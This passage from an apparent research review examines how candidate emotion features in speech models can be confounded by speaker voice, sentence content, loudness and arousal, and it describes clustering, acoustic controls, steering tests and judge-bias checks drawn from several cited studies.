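| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
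| Convolutional network with LSTM layers | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Convolutional network with GRU layers | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

Accuracy fell in all 21 combinations. The smallest drop was 6.9 points, for the wav2vec2 classifier on EMO-DB, and the largest was 63.1 points, for the plain convolutional network on SAVEE. EmoFormer's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6% on EARS, even though that dataset has more speakers.

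The two conditions differ in more than whether the voices are familiar. In the first, four recognisers had trained on altered copies of the test clips, for example at a different pitch. These four lost 29 to 63 points, while the other three lost 7 to 31. The recognisers also differ in design, so the copies may not explain the whole gap, but the largest losses in the audit are poor estimates of how much recognisers rely on voices.

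The second condition also leaves fewer voices to learn from. On SAVEE, one of the four speakers is used for testing and another for deciding when to stop training, so only two remain for training. A recogniser would struggle to learn seven emotions from two people even if it had not memorised any speakers.

A small fall in accuracy can also be misleading if accuracy was low to begin with. The image transformer lost only 8.3 points on EMO-DB, but it started at 61.7%. The size of the fall also depends on the number of emotions. On four emotions instead of seven, the same recogniser fell from 80.4% to 77.4% on EMO-DB, and the recurrent network fell from 88.2% to 81.3%. Feature research uses those four emotions (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech) most often.

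The audit shows that a classifier can score above 90% on a collection of acted speech and do much worse on speakers it wasn't trained on, but this doesn't mean that 7% or 63% of emotion features are confounded. A classifier learns from the emotion labels and can combine hundreds of inputs into a pattern that fits one actor's anger. SAE features and neurons are learned before anyone uses those labels, so nobody has fitted them to the actors in the collection. Researchers can still fit them indirectly, by picking the best of thousands of features on a few voices, but that is a weaker form of fitting.

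A fall in accuracy also doesn't show how many of a classifier's input features failed. The classifier could lose 30 points because every feature responds a little less to new voices, or because a few important ones stop responding altogether. Most of the audited recognisers learned from acoustic measurements or spectrograms, without a pretrained model. The exception is the wav2vec2 classifier, whose falls in accuracy are the most relevant because it most resembles the models in which researchers look for emotion features.

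One figure in the audit does carry over to single features. The paper that introduced the wav2vec2 recogniser reported 75.7% on new RAVDESS speakers, and 84.3% after rescaling each speaker's data by that speaker's own averages. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count the rescaling as a leak because it uses the test recordings. The sign count makes a similar adjustment when it subtracts each speaker's neutral average. That is fair for testing whether a feature responds to anger, but a monitor has no neutral recording to subtract for a new speaker. A researcher who wants to use the feature in a monitor should also fix a threshold on some speakers and test it on others.

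### Predicting the speaker from the feature

Researchers can also reverse the test and try to identify the speaker from the feature's activation. Makiuchi, Uto and Shinoda (2021) did this earlier with whole sets of features in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with High-Level Speech and Text Features*. Their recogniser passed speech through a narrow layer that had to keep enough information to classify the emotion and help rebuild the sound. A separate input supplied the speaker's identity for the rebuilding, so there was little need for the narrow layer to encode it.

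They then trained a classifier to name the speaker from the output of the narrow layer. With eight speakers in each round, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 17.6% of the time, and 22.9% with a wider layer. The narrow layer had therefore removed most, but not all, of the information about the speaker.

This is the only speaker test that needs the same people in training and testing, because a classifier can't identify a speaker who wasn't in its training data. Makiuchi and colleagues trained on 80% of each speaker's clips and tested on the rest. In a crossed collection, the test clips should contain different sentences from the training clips, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising how one actor reads one line.

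The accuracy of naming one speaker out of 24 is a poor measure of how much a single feature depends on speaker identity. Suppose a feature fires on every clip by one actor and on no others. A classifier using this feature will always identify him, but it can only guess among the other 23 actors, and will be right once in 23 times. Its overall accuracy is 2/24, or 8.3%, compared with 4.2% for guessing, so the feature would seem to carry little speaker information even though it detects one voice perfectly.

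It is better to measure how often each actor's clips activate the feature more strongly than clips by other actors. This rate is about 50% if the feature does not respond to that actor's voice and 100% if the feature is a detector for that actor. The researcher compares the highest of the 24 actors' rates with the highest rate after shuffling the speaker labels within each sentence and emotion.

It is best to start with neutral clips, because a feature that distinguishes one actor from the others when they all speak neutrally is responding to something about that actor's voice. Results on angry clips are harder to interpret, because some actors perform anger more forcefully than others and an anger feature should reflect that. Researchers should also test for gender, because a feature can respond to a group of voices without distinguishing the speakers within it. Classifiers that Diwan and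 colleagues trained on only two features from Qwen3-TTS predicted gender well, among other properties.

A feature that fails this test may still be useful, depending on the size of the effect. Suppose its average activation ranges across actors from 1 to 2 on neutral clips and from 8 to 10 on angry clips. With enough clips, a classifier could identify some of the actors from the feature, but no actor's voice alone raises the average close to its level on angry clips.

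### Clustering the voices

Many large speech corpora have no reliable speaker labels. For these, researchers can compute a speaker embedding for each clip that strongly activates the feature, then group the clips by similarity. If hundreds of clips fall into one or two groups, the feature probably responds to a particular voice or kind of voice.

Diwan and colleagues did this with agglomerative clustering. The distance between two clips is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. Each clip starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their clips until that distance exceeds 0.4. Suppose clips A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C 0.35, and B and C 0.55. The algorithm merges A and B first. The average distance from C to the pair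 is then 0.45, so C stays separate, even though it is within 0.4 of A.

The method can find voice features that a count of speaker labels would miss, because it groups together people with similar voices and clips of one person with several labels. The features that passed Diwan and colleagues' automatic checks had clips with a median of 26 speaker labels per feature, but most of those features had five voice groups or fewer, as did about a fifth of all the features with enough clips to test.

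The number of groups is a crude summary, partly because the number of strongly activating clips ranged from 20 to 11,778 per feature. A feature could have 11 groups even if 990 of its 1,000 clips come from one voice and the other ten come from ten different people. To account for uneven shares, researchers can calculate the effective number of voices, 1/Σp², where p is each group's share of the clips. If 24 voices contribute equally, the result is 24. If one contributes half the clips and the other 23 share the rest equally, it is 3.8. In the example with 1,000 clips, it is 1.02.

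A real anger feature will fire mostly on angry clips, so if only a few people in the corpus ever get angry, those clips will form few groups. As a baseline, the researcher should also cluster an equal number of randomly chosen angry clips.

### Emotion in the speaker embedding

Emotion changes speaker embeddings, although clustering assumes that they describe only the voice. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found this in *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings* when they tested three widely used embedding networks on ESD and IEMOCAP. They grouped neutral clips by speaker with three clustering methods, then did the same with a pool of angry, happy, sad and surprised clips. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groups match the speakers perfectly and about 0 if the match is no better than chance.

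The score was lower for emotional speech in 14 of the 18 combinations of network, method and collection, unchanged in three and slightly higher in one. With the d-vector, the oldest type of network, one method's score fell from 0.43 to 0.24 on IEMOCAP. With ECAPA-TDNN, a newer network, another method's score fell from 1.00 to 0.87 on ESD, while the score for agglomerative clustering stayed at 0.99. In all 18 combinations, each speaker's emotional clips were also less tightly grouped relative to their distance from other speakers' clips. Background noise or overlapping speech may explain some of the fall on IEMOCAP, but not the fall on ESD's studio recordings.

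A check based on these embeddings can therefore reject a genuine anger feature. Suppose two people's neutral embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of c, and anger adds the same vector, of length s and perpendicular to both, to each of them. The distance between their angry clips is then

(1 − c) / (1 + s²).

If c is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the two people's neutral clips are 0.5 apart but their angry clips are only 0.37 apart, so the algorithm separates the neutral clips and merges the angry ones. Because anger has made the embeddings more alike, a feature that fired on both people's anger would seem to follow a single voice.

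The opposite error is also possible. If anger and sadness move one person's embedding in different directions, that person's clips can split into two groups, and a feature for their voice will seem to cover two people.

The problem is worse if the researcher uses embeddings to correct the feature's score. For example, the researcher might predict the feature's activation from the embedding, subtract the prediction, and check whether the remainder still differs between angry and neutral clips. If the embedding carries emotion, the subtraction also removes some or all of the real response to anger. The loss could be large, because at least one text-to-speech system seems to take much of the emotion from the speaker embedding.

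A good remedy is to average the embeddings of several neutral recordings of each person and assign the result to all of that person's clips, including the angry ones. Because this vector is the same for every emotion, it cannot capture the difference between a person's angry and neutral speech. For the clustering test, the researcher clusters the neutral embeddings of the people who speak in the strongest clips, instead of the clips themselves.

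Averaging over any available clips is less safe. Makiuchi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen utterances per speaker, which smooths out differences between clips. But if a speaker is angry in most of the recordings, the average would still reflect that anger.

The neutral average requires speaker labels and neutral speech from each person, which collections of natural speech often lack. Without them, the random angry clips described earlier are the best baseline, because their embeddings contain anger too. Another option is an embedding that carries less emotion. Lin and colleagues trained a network to separate speaker identity from emotion, which usually improved grouping by speaker. But they divided the clips at random, so the same ten speakers appeared in training and testing, and the improvement may not hold for new voices.

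### Perpendicular directions for voice and emotion

Zhang, Cao and Wu (2026) argue in *DUET* that models keep emotion and voice apart. They trained two linear classifiers on the activations of F5-TTS, a text-to-speech model, one to predict emotion and the other to predict the speaker. The two classifiers' directions had a mean cosine of 0.029, or an angle of about 88 degrees. They conclude that steering along the emotion direction leaves the speaker's identity nearly unchanged. They also found that the same emotion was much more alike across speakers in the model's activations than in the sound itself.

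This is encouraging for F5-TTS as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any particular feature, because nearly all directions in a space with many dimensions are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in D dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πD)). For vectors of 1,024 numbers, like those in Qwen3-TTS, that is 0.025, almost the same as the figure for emotion and voice. The result therefore shows that the two directions are no more closely related than chance would predict. The same paper reports cosines of 0.05 and 0.03 between emotion directions from recorded speech and from generated speech in two other models, and Zhang and colleagues take those to mean that one direction cannot replace the other.

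A mean cosine can also hide an overlap. Three emotions and ten speakers give 30 pairs of emotion and speaker directions. If the two directions in one pair were identical and those in the other 29 pairs were perpendicular, the mean cosine would be 1/30, or about 0.033. Principal angles are a better measure. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the span of the emotion directions and any direction in the span of the speaker directions. In this example it is zero, which reveals the overlap.

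Even a small cosine between the speaker and emotion directions can matter because voices differ so much. Zhang and colleagues found that emotion accounts for only 8.5% of the variation in F5-TTS's activations, and that most of the rest comes from speaker identity and other details. Suppose two voices are 20 units apart along the speaker direction, and anger moves an activation by 2 units along the emotion direction. If the cosine is 0.029, switching voices changes the emotion reading by 0.58 units, which is 29% of the effect of anger.

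The main difficulty is that a candidate feature can point halfway between the emotion and voice directions, even if those two are exactly perpendicular. It then has a cosine of 0.71 with each and responds equally to both. Neither SAE training nor a difference in means rules this out.

A test for speaker identity should measure how much a candidate feature's value changes when the speaker changes but the emotion doesn't. If the recordings include every speaker in every emotion, the researcher can average each speaker's neutral activations, project each average onto the feature's direction, and compare the spread across speakers with the shift that anger causes. For a difference-in-means vector, it also helps to recalculate the direction from other speakers and see whether it changes, as Kuli did in Moshi.

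## Testing the survivors: loudness, arousal and steering

A feature that only measures loudness could pass every check so far. Actors tend to raise their voices in anger whatever the sentence is, so the feature would activate more strongly on the angry clip in most matched pairs, including pairs with new sentences and new speakers. Loudness helps convey anger, but the feature would also fire at a cheerful shout or when someone stood too close to the microphone, so it would be wrong to call it an anger feature.

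### Removing loudness and pitch

Peng and Nuchged checked whether simple measurements of the sound could explain the emotion information they had found inside five audio-language models. They used CREMA-D and VESUS, a collection in which ten actors read more than 250 short, neutral phrases in every emotion. In CREMA-D, angry clips averaged 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, which is nearly five times the sound pressure. A randomly chosen angry clip was louder than a randomly chosen sad one 98% of the time. In VESUS, the gap was 5.5 decibels, and the angry clip was louder 74% of the time.

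In a layer near the end of each model, they searched for the three directions that best separated anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, excluding the directions the model uses to produce its own answer. A classifier using only these three directions correctly labeled 48 to 95% of clips from speakers not included in the search, depending on the model and the collection.

The simplest control uses only measurements of the sound, with nothing from the model. Peng and Nuchged took ten measurements of each clip, covering its length, the share of it that is voiced, its pitch and its loudness. A classifier using these measurements was right 64% of the time on CREMA-D and 34% on VESUS, compared with about 25% for guessing. Adding ten more, such as the roughness of the voice and the shape of the pitch curve, raised its accuracy to 66% and 38%. On CREMA-D, the twenty measurements did about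 as well as the three directions in one of the models, Phi-4-MM, which reached 67%. The directions in the other four models reached 82 to 95%.

The second control subtracts whatever the measurements can predict. For a direction with reading s and measurements x₁ to x₁₀, a linear regression on the training speakers supplies the constants in

r = s − (a + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀),

and the classifier then has to identify the emotion from the remainder r. Peng and Nuchged repeated this with all twenty measurements, and again with decision trees in place of the linear formula, since trees can capture curved relationships and combinations of measurements.

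For the third control, they scaled every clip to the same loudness, ran the models again and repeated the search for directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each control.

| Model and collection | No control | Ten measurements removed | Twenty removed | Twenty removed with trees | Loudness equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 94.9 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 75.2 | 94.9 |
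| Audio Flamingo 3, CREMA-D | 94.0 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 85.8 | 65.5 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 85.7 |
| Kimi-Audio, CREMA-D | 82.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 66.8 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 65.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, VESUS | 69.0 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 60.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 46.3 | 58.4 |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 56.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 57.0 |
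| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 56.1 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 54.4 |
| Phi-4-MM, VESUS | 48.1 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 47.5 |

Accuracy stayed above chance in every case. After the strictest removal, Audio Flamingo 3 kept about 73% of its advantage over guessing on CREMA-D, and Phi-4-MM kept only 23%. Peng and Nuchged note that the remaining advantage may still be acoustic, because twenty measurements do not describe everything about a voice, and they warn against reading it as an abstract representation of emotion.

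A large drop doesn't prove there is a problem either, because the regression also removes genuine emotion. Suppose an anger feature is 10 on every angry clip and 0 on every neutral one, and pitch is 200 Hz in the angry clips and 150 Hz in the neutral ones. The formula 0.2 × pitch − 30 predicts the feature exactly, so subtracting the prediction leaves 0 everywhere, even though the feature separated angry from neutral clips perfectly.

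A fairer test compares clips within each emotion. If a feature measures loudness, it should be higher in louder angry clips than in quieter ones. Peng and Nuchged calculated how well the three directions predicted each measurement, first across all clips and then after subtracting each emotion's average. For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the directions predicted up to 63% of the variation in a measurement across all clips, but only 6% within emotions. For Kimi-Audio, they predicted 75% and 37%, both for how much the loudness varies during a clip. Kimi-Audio's directions therefore seem to vary somewhat with loudness itself, while Qwen2-Audio's are related to it mainly because both change with the emotion.

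Equalising the loudness changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the directions hardly depend on a recording's overall loudness. The control does not affect pitch or changes in loudness within a clip. Some of the models may also adjust input volume automatically, in which case the control would have had little to remove.

These results are for sets of three directions that Peng and Nuchged chose with the help of emotion labels. A single SAE feature or neuron could behave quite differently. A researcher can run the same controls on one feature, and can also test it directly by playing the model neutral clips at several volumes. If the feature's activation rises with volume alone, it is at least partly a loudness feature.

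### Arousal

Arousal is how energetic an emotional state is, as distinct from how pleasant it is. Anger, happiness and surprise are usually high in arousal, and sadness is usually low. A feature that tracks arousal would separate angry from neutral speech in every voice and every sentence, and it could pass the acoustic controls too. Only a comparison of anger with happiness or surprise would show that the feature isn't specific to anger.

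Kuli made this comparison for difference-in-means vectors in Moshi, the model that listens and speaks at the same time. At layer 24, the cosine between the anger and surprise vectors was 0.60. Even two vectors for the same emotion would not have a cosine of 1, because each also reflects the particular voices and clips used to build it. To measure how much a vector changes when only the speakers change, Kuli built each one twice, once from each half of the ten speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, which is the right baseline for the 0.60. The comparison with surprise also used different speakers for each vector, since vectors from the same speakers look more alike than they should.

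By this measure, swapping anger for surprise changed the vector barely more than swapping one group of speakers for another. Happiness had a self-agreement of 0.60 and a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. Sadness was clearly distinct, as its self-agreement was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

A simple model shows how much the emotions share. Suppose each vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length a that all high-arousal emotions have in common, one of length s that is specific to the emotion, and one of length n that comes from the particular speakers. The expected cosines are then

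same emotion, different speakers: (a² + s²) / (a² + s² + n²)

different emotion, different speakers: a² / (a² + s² + n²)

Dividing the second by the first gives a²/(a² + s²), the shared proportion of whatever stays the same when the speakers change. This is 0.60/0.65, or 92%, for anger and surprise, and 0.59/0.60, or 98%, for happiness and surprise. These figures are rough because they depend on the vectors for different emotions being equally reproducible. With only ten speakers, a margin of 0.01 could also depend on how the speakers are split, so a researcher repeating the test should average over many of the 126 possible splits into halves.

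Despite this overlap, a classifier trained on Moshi's activations at layer 24 distinguished anger, happiness and surprise in new speakers with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information that separates the three emotions, but contrasting each emotion only with neutral speech mostly captures what they have in common. A researcher who wants a vector for anger in particular could subtract the average for happiness and surprise instead of the average for neutral speech.

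Kuli then added the vectors while Moshi spoke 720 neutral sentences whose words he had fixed in advance. The recogniser emotion2vec estimated the probability of each emotion. The table gives its average for the requested emotion, its average for the strongest competing emotion other than neutral, and its score for real recordings of the requested emotion. The last column is the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words that came out wrong.

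| Steered towards | Requested emotion | Strongest competitor | Real recordings | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | | 24.3 |
| Anger | 0.18 | 0.33 (happiness) | 0.72 | 32.2 |
| Happiness | 0.48 | 0.28 (surprise) | 0.63 | 61.8 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.04 (happiness) | 0.45 | 51.4 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.46 (happiness) | 0.46 | 71.5 |

Sadness, which had the distinct vector, was the only emotion to reach the score of real recordings. Steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that the recogniser classified as happy. Four random vectors of the same length changed the emotion scores and word errors only slightly, so the results come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the activations in general.

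Removing part of what the vectors share helped in one case, anger. Kuli found the direction that best summarised all four vectors. The three high-arousal vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with it, and the sadness vector only 0.25, as one would expect if the direction represents arousal. With half of this shared part removed, the anger vector raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29, the happiness score fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and word errors fell to about the unsteered level. With all of it removed, the anger score dropped to 0.02. High arousal is part of what makes speech sound angry, so an anger feature unrelated to arousal would also be suspicious. Steering toward surprise got worse whenever Kuli removed any of the shared part.

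The study covers one model, one collection of recordings and one automatic judge, with no human listeners. Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi, which got almost a quarter of the words wrong before any steering. Moshi's limits account for some of the failures. When Kuli had it reproduce real angry recordings without steering, the anger score fell from 0.79 to 0.32, so we couldn't expect any vector to reach the score of a real recording. Those limits don't explain the failure on surprise, which Moshi reproduced fairly well.

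### Side effects on words and voice

Steering can also test a feature. Raising a feature that tracks anger in the voice should make the speech angrier without changing the words or the speaker's identity. If the feature tracks a particular speaker's voice instead, raising it would change who seems to be speaking, and if it tracks a word or sound, raising it would probably change the words.

The word error rate measures the damage to the words. A transcription system writes down what it hears, and the researcher compares this with the intended text:

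WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the text. If "The train leaves at nine" comes back as "The train leaves nine", the rate is 1/5, or 20%. Transcription systems may make more mistakes on emotional speech even when people understand it, so the useful figure is the increase over a suitable comparison, such as unsteered speech with the same emotion. In their study of speech-generating models, Zhao and colleagues used the text that a model writes alongside its audio instead of transcribing the audio. That method can detect changes to the message but not mumbled speech.

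Speaker similarity measures how much steering damages the voice. It is the cosine between the speaker embeddings of the steered and unsteered speech. Du and colleagues call it a conservative proxy because emotion alone can lower it.

Neutral speech from IndexTTS2 was steered in three ways: with the six features selected for the emotion, with six random features from the same dictionary, and with a difference-in-means vector. The table gives the word error rate in percent and the speaker similarity.

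| Steered with | Anger: word errors | Anger: speaker | Happiness: word errors | Happiness: speaker | Sadness: word errors | Sadness: speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 0.3 | 0.569 | 2.2 | 0.515 | 1.5 | 0.481 |
| Random features | 1.4 | 0.628 | 6.0 | 0.461 | 1.7 | 0.637 |
| Difference in means | 0.1 | 0.552 | 4.0 | 0.495 | 1.9 | 0.516 |

Steering left the words almost unchanged. The selected features caused fewer errors than random ones for all three emotions, which is good evidence that they do not encode particular words or sounds. When Du and colleagues steered much harder, the selected features gave an error rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for the difference-in-means vector.

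The result for the voice is harder to interpret. For anger and especially sadness, the selected features changed the speaker embedding more than random features did. This may be the normal effect of emotion on the embedding, but the features may also carry information about the voices in the style recordings. Two measurements would help distinguish these explanations. The first is the speaker similarity between neutral and emotional speech that the same system produces without steering, which shows how much emotion alone lowers the similarity. Du and colleagues already generated such pairs for their steering tests. The second is whether steering moves the output closer to the embeddings of the actors in the style recordings. A feature that carries only emotion should not do this.

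Du and colleagues also raised one selected feature alone. Average pitch rose from 168 to 191 Hz, or about two semitones, and average energy rose by 16%, while clip length did not change significantly. Excited speech shows the same changes, so acoustic measurements can confirm that a feature affects the voice, but not which emotion it conveys.

All these experiments used neutral sentences. A claim that a feature controls tone of voice independently of the words is worth testing on sentences whose words suggest a different emotion, for example by raising an anger feature while the model reads out a birthday greeting. A feature that only works with suitable words, like the invented one that needed both cues, would have little effect on the greeting. The transcript should still match the greeting.

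### The intended emotion against the others

A feature for arousal would also do well in a steering test that measured only anger. Researchers who study neurons therefore raise the activation of neurons selected for anger and compare the change for anger with the change for the other emotions.

Zhao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons in audio-language models while the models named the emotion in recordings. With the two better selection methods, accuracy on the intended emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, and accuracy on the other emotions fell by less than one point on average. Amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. The models answered by choosing a number from a list, and Zhao and colleagues shuffled the numbers for every question, so a neuron that favoured one number couldn't have produced the gains. However, because the test measures the models' answers,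 it would also detect neurons that represent the idea of anger in the answer rather than the sound of anger in the recording.

Averaging over the other emotions can hide the fact that a feature tracks arousal. Suppose that amplifying an arousal neuron raises accuracy by three points on anger and happiness, and lowers it by three points on sadness and neutral speech. The average change for the emotions other than anger is (3 − 3 − 3)/3, or −1, so the gain on anger exceeds it by four points. The largest such gap in the study was 4.1. Researchers should therefore report each pair of emotions separately. Zhao and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-Omni, and found that amplifying the neurons more strongly spread the effect further to other emotions.

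Steering can also push activations to values that they never reach in ordinary use, and a matched pair offers a way to avoid this. The researcher transfers only the feature's part of the difference from the angry recording to the neutral one. For a feature with direction u, of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_neutral + [u · (h_angry − h_neutral)] u.

Everything else about the neutral recording stays the same, and the feature takes on a value that the model itself produced. Peng and Nuchged did this with four directions at a time, including the three from the acoustic controls, and with pairs of recordings in any two of the four emotions. Transferring these directions changed the models' answers at most 2.1 percentage points more often than transferring four random directions. The answer moved to the other recording's emotion significantly more often in only one of the ten combinations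 of model and collection. Transferring the whole activation changed 14 to 88% of the answers, so the models could in principle respond to a transfer.

So a model can contain a signal that tracks emotion well but hardly use it. A feature that fails this test is not necessarily a confound, and it might still be useful for monitoring, though not for control.

### Whether the judge shares the confound

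Most steering results depend on an automatic judge of emotion. If the judge treats loud speech as angry speech, steering with a loudness feature will raise the anger score, and the feature will be mistaken for an anger feature. Du and colleagues, Kuli, and Zhao and colleagues in their work on speech-generating models all relied on versions of emotion2vec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used three different judges.

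Kuli found that emotion2vec, the judge, classifies silence as sad, and therefore scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound. Sad steering increased voiced sound from 2.0 to 3.6 seconds a clip, which suggests much slower speech. Slow speech is a real sign of sadness, but if the steered clips also had longer pauses, emotion2vec may have scored them as sadder than a listener would. This could partly explain why they scored higher than real sad recordings.

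Even the judge's basic accuracy is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that emotion2vec named the right emotion for 97.6% of 500 ESD clips. Kuli's figures for 320 real ESD clips average only 64%, with 45% each for sadness and surprise. The two studies used different clips and may have allowed different answers, but a researcher who takes the judge's accuracy from another paper could still be badly wrong.

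Zhao and colleagues added a second emotion recogniser, the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni, to check for bias towards the words. They describe emotion2vec as relying mainly on sound, while a model built on a language model may rely more on the words. If both models detect the requested emotion, the words or a quirk of one recogniser are less likely to explain the result. The two models could still share a confound if both learned from similar collections of acted speech.

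Listeners are the best check, and they sometimes contradict the automatic score. For anger, Du and colleagues' automatic score rated six random features nearly as highly as the selected ones. But when twenty people rated how well the speech conveyed the emotion, on a scale from 0 to 5, they gave 3.22 to the selected features, 3.10 to the difference-in-means vector and 1.82 to the random features.

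The likely cause is the scale of the automatic score, which is the cosine similarity between the steered speech and an average of real recordings. Kuli found that even two unrelated recordings have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in emotion2vec, so most scores fall in a narrow range near the top. He spread the scores out by subtracting the average embedding before computing the similarity. Another remedy is to also report the scores of neutral speech and real emotional speech, as Du and colleagues do for some of their results.

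In the study of speech-generating models, listeners preferred steered speech to unsteered speech 62% of the time on average, a noticeable but modest effect compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Listeners also hear louder voices as angrier, so asking only how angry the speech sounds cannot distinguish an anger feature from a loudness feature. It would help to ask separately which emotion they hear, with excitement among the choices, and whether the steered voice still sounds like the same person.

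A researcher can also test the judge first, by taking neutral recordings not used in the study and making them louder, slower or higher in pitch, one change at a time. In CREMA-D, anger is about 14 decibels louder than sadness. If making a neutral recording 14 decibels louder leads the judge to report anger, its judgment of a feature that raises the volume is weak evidence.

### Separating the factors during training

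All these tests apply after a search has produced candidates. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* starts earlier, by training the SAE to send linguistic information (the words) and paralinguistic information (everything else in the speech) along separate routes. If the separation works, a feature on the paralinguistic route is much less likely to respond to a particular word or phrase, so fewer candidates should fail the sentence-content tests.

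Emotion and speaker identity are both paralinguistic, so they share a route through the model, and one feature could respond to both. Arousal and loudness are on that route too. A researcher looking there for an anger feature still has to test the candidates on new speakers, compare anger with happiness and surprise, and check how steering changes the voice.

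## How many candidates turn out to be confounded

Nobody seems to have published how many features in a list of candidate emotion features fail the sentence checks, the speaker checks, or both. Some studies come close. Du and colleagues scored their features on matched pairs, but published only the best six for each emotion. Zhao and colleagues tested emotion neurons in speech-generating models on new speakers and new sentences, but they steered each set of neurons as a group, so the results can't show how many neurons would have failed individually.

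Three other studies measured relevant rates, but they counted different things, so averaging or multiplying their percentages would make no sense.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diwan and colleagues | Features whose strongest clips came from five or fewer groups of similar voices | 3,583 features with enough clips to test | 19.5% |
| Diwan and colleagues | The same | The 684 of those features that passed three automatic tests | 63.7% |
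| Ma and colleagues | Features that responded when a few words were added to unrelated text | The top 100 candidates for reasoning, in each of 14 settings | 45–90% |
| Zhao and colleagues (multilingual study) | Variation that differed between languages | All emotion-related variation in the top 0.5% of neurons, in each of four models | 41–70% |

The table omits Baah-Mensah and Owusu's audit because the audit measured how much accuracy whole classifiers lost on new speakers, not how many features failed.

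### Voice features in Qwen3-TTS

Diwan and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS. They drew 500 at random from the 3,583 features that had at least 20 strongly activating clips and 20 clips with no activation. Gemini wrote a label for each feature, and the feature then had to pass three tests:

- Gemini listened to 11 clips, ten that activated the feature strongly and one that did not, and tried to pick out the odd one. It had to succeed in at least three of five rounds, which would happen by guessing less than 1% of the time.
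- Gemini used the label to predict which of 20 new clips activated the feature, with the 75% pass mark described earlier.
- Gemini wrote two more labels, one from the original clips and one from new ones, and compared each with the first label. A label with the same meaning scored 1, an overlapping one 0.5 and any other 0. The average had to be at least 0.5.

Of the 500 SAE features, 92 passed all three tests, compared with 17 of 500 random directions and one of 500 principal components. The 17 random directions are not necessarily mistakes, because a random direction still picks up some of the information in the activations, such as the difference between male and female voices.

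Of the 72 features whose labels described a kind of voice, 37 were labelled as male narrators or synthetic-sounding reading voices, 14 as female voices, and 21 as other types, such as sports presenters and gravelly-voiced men. Among the remaining 20, five were for accents, four for laughter and three for recording conditions. None of the groups was an emotion, although laughter comes close. This doesn't show that the layer lacks emotion features, because the three collections in the corpus that contain acted emotion supplied only about 1% of its clips, and an earlier version of Gemini was poor at naming emotions.

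Diwan and colleagues then tested the rest of the 3,583 features, and another 592 passed, for a total of 684. When they clustered the voices, 699 of the 3,583 features had clips from five or fewer voice groups, including 518 with only one or two. Of the 684 features that passed, 63.7% (about 436) had five or fewer groups. So about 62% of the features with few voice groups passed, compared with 9% of the others.

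Diwan and colleagues suggest that a model that copies voices may contain many voice features because it needs a lot of capacity for timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice. They also suggest that timbre may be easier for Gemini to detect, describe and verify than other properties, which would help voice features pass. Ease of labelling probably explains more of the gap between 19.5% and 63.7%, because the lower figure counts every eligible feature, whether or not Gemini could label it. Having more voice features in the model would be expected to raise both percentages.

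The count of 72 seems approximate, because in the human check people's judgments matched the feature's activation only 64.4% of the time for labels that had passed and 51.0% for labels that had failed. People would score 64.4% if they could apply just 29% of the labels perfectly and had to guess at the rest. More likely, many labels are partly right, but either way a label such as "raspy male podcast voice" is a loose guide to what activates the feature. The voice groups are more reliable evidence because the clustering doesn't use the labels.

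Diwan and colleagues chose features without regard to emotion, so neither percentage is a failure rate for emotion candidates. But the percentages do show how a researcher could end up with a shortlist full of voice features. If the researcher keeps only features that an AI model can label convincingly, the share covering just a few kinds of voice could rise from about one in five to nearly two in three, before anyone has looked at emotion.

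### Added words and reasoning features

Ma and colleagues measured the closest thing to a failure rate for the sentence checks, but they studied text models and a different concept, reasoning. Their 14 settings are seven combinations of model and layer, each tested with two datasets of step-by-step reasoning, one on maths problems and one on general questions. Across the settings, 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates (74%) responded when trigger words were inserted into ordinary web text, though some features are counted more than once. Including the appendix experiments with other models and scores widens the range from 45–90% to 43–96%.

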